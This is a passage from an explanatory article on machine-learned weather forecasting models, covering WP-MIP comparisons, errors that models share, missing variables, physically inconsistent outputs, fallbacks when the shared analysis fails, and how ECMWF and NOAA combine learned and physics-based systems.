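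The Canadian and NOAA learned models were more accurate from day 3 to day 7 when they started from ECMWF's analysis instead of their own centres' analyses. This may be because ECMWF's analysis is better starting data, or because both models were trained on ECMWF analyses and do better with familiar input. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues plan to compare them with the German model, which was not trained on ECMWF's data.

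WP-MIP does not yet cover ensembles, and its single test year, 2024, contains few extremes. One optional part adds daily forecasts for tropical cyclones, and another extends forecasts to 15 days. Operational meteorologists will judge rainfall forecasts without knowing which model made them. As developers fine-tune models on newer data, 2024 will stop being a fair test year, so future rounds will need new dates or live forecasts.

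### Errors that models share

Forecasters often gain confidence when several models agree. But if n models have equally large errors, and each pair has an error correlation of r, the error of their average is

√( (1 + (n − 1)r) / n )

times that of one model. With five models and independent errors, averaging cuts the error by 55%. With a correlation of 0.8, it cuts the error by only 8%. Five learned models with the same training data may therefore add little to the evidence from one.

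WP-MIP has found a likely example. Most of the learned models' forecasts became steadily colder at 500 hPa with lead time, whereas most physics-based models had a stable bias. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues suggest that temperature differences between ERA5 and the analyses used for fine-tuning may have caused this cooling. The German model, the only learned model not trained on ERA5, had a stable bias, which fits the explanation but does not prove it, because this model also differed in its grid and training method. Canada's hybrid inherited the cooling from the learned model that steers it.

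Combining models helps most when their errors differ. Messori and colleagues cite a study of low-level winds over the South China Sea in which Pangu-Weather made strong jets too weak and ECMWF's physics-based model made them too strong, so a combination benefited from the opposite biases. But some errors affect both kinds of model. ECMWF warns that AIFS ENS and the IFS ensemble both have difficulty forecasting easterly waves, a type of tropical disturbance, over central Africa, so agreement between them there is weaker evidence than usual that the forecast is right.

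A model that is better on average can also fail in the situations that matter most. In a study of the western United States that Messori and colleagues review, learned models beat physics-based ones on average at lead times beyond two weeks. But the learned models made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physics-based models predicted reasonably well. Services can look for this problem by listing a model's worst 1% of forecasts and checking whether they share a season, region or weather pattern.

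### Missing variables and impossible fields

A good temperature forecast may not be enough for a warning. During the 2023 humid heatwave in South Asia, the danger to people depended on humidity as well as temperature. The learned models in a study that Messori and colleagues cite did not forecast near-ground humidity directly, and they underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh. Estimating a missing variable from others adds error that the model's own scorecard does not measure.

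AIFS ENS has a similar limitation, because its six-hourly output cannot show whether a storm's strongest winds will arrive at 07:00 or 11:00. A port needs another forecast to decide when to stop its cranes.

Some forecast values are physically impossible, such as the negative rainfall that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues mention in certain AIFS forecasts. Software can detect these automatically. Values that are plausible individually but inconsistent together, such as heavy rain under a clear sky, are harder to find. ECMWF expects AIFS ENS to be less physically consistent than the IFS. This matters most to users who feed several variables into another model, such as one for river flow or air pollution, because that model may respond badly to combinations that do not occur in nature.

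### Fallbacks and the shared analysis

Running AIFS and the IFS in parallel protects a service if the IFS forecast stops after the analysis is complete, because AIFS can still run. It does not protect against a failed analysis, which leaves both models without their normal starting state. A flawed analysis is more dangerous than a missing one because the two models can then agree on a wrong forecast without triggering an alarm.

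An analysis from another centre would be a more independent fallback. WP-MIP suggests that this is practical for some learned models, since the Canadian and NOAA models can start from either their own centre's analysis or ECMWF's, though they are somewhat less accurate when they start from their own. A service should rehearse the switch, because an unfamiliar analysis can cause new faults.

AI-DOP could eventually offer another way to produce forecasts, as it does not need an analysis and can produce results within minutes of the latest observations. But it currently uses only a limited set of observations and receives them through the same processing system as 4D-Var, so a failure in that system could stop both.

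### How services divide the work

ECMWF issues forecasts from both its learned system, AIFS, and its physics-based system, the IFS. According to its guide, AIFS ENS needs little enough computing to allow larger or more frequent ensembles, while the IFS still supplies the analysis and many products that AIFS lacks.

NOAA likewise introduced AIGFS to complement the GFS rather than replace it. Shi and colleagues give faster delivery and lower computing costs as the reasons, and say the learned model has different kinds of error from the GFS. NOAA also runs a learned ensemble, AIGEFS, beside its physics-based ensemble, GEFS, and combines the two in a third system, HGEFS. Ocean News' *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that AIGEFS extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours over GEFS in early results, and that HGEFS consistently beat both. One would expect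 the combined system to do better if the two ensembles make partly different errors.

Canada, the UK Met Office and ECMWF are also developing hybrids that use spectral nudging. In WP-MIP, the Canadian and British hybrids had about the same RMSE as ECMWF's physics-based model. Their errors were 0.1–0.2 °C larger than those of the learned models that steered them, apparently because the hybrids kept more small-scale variability. But the hybrids produce the full set of weather variables. Learned models do not, and McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues give this as a main reason why they cannot yet replace physics-based models directly.

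A country that cannot afford to run a global physics-based model can use a learned model to produce its own forecasts on modest hardware. This could support the United Nations' aim of early warnings for everyone by the end of 2027. The country's weather service would still need an analysis from a larger centre, and enough reliable local stations to find out where the forecasts are wrong.
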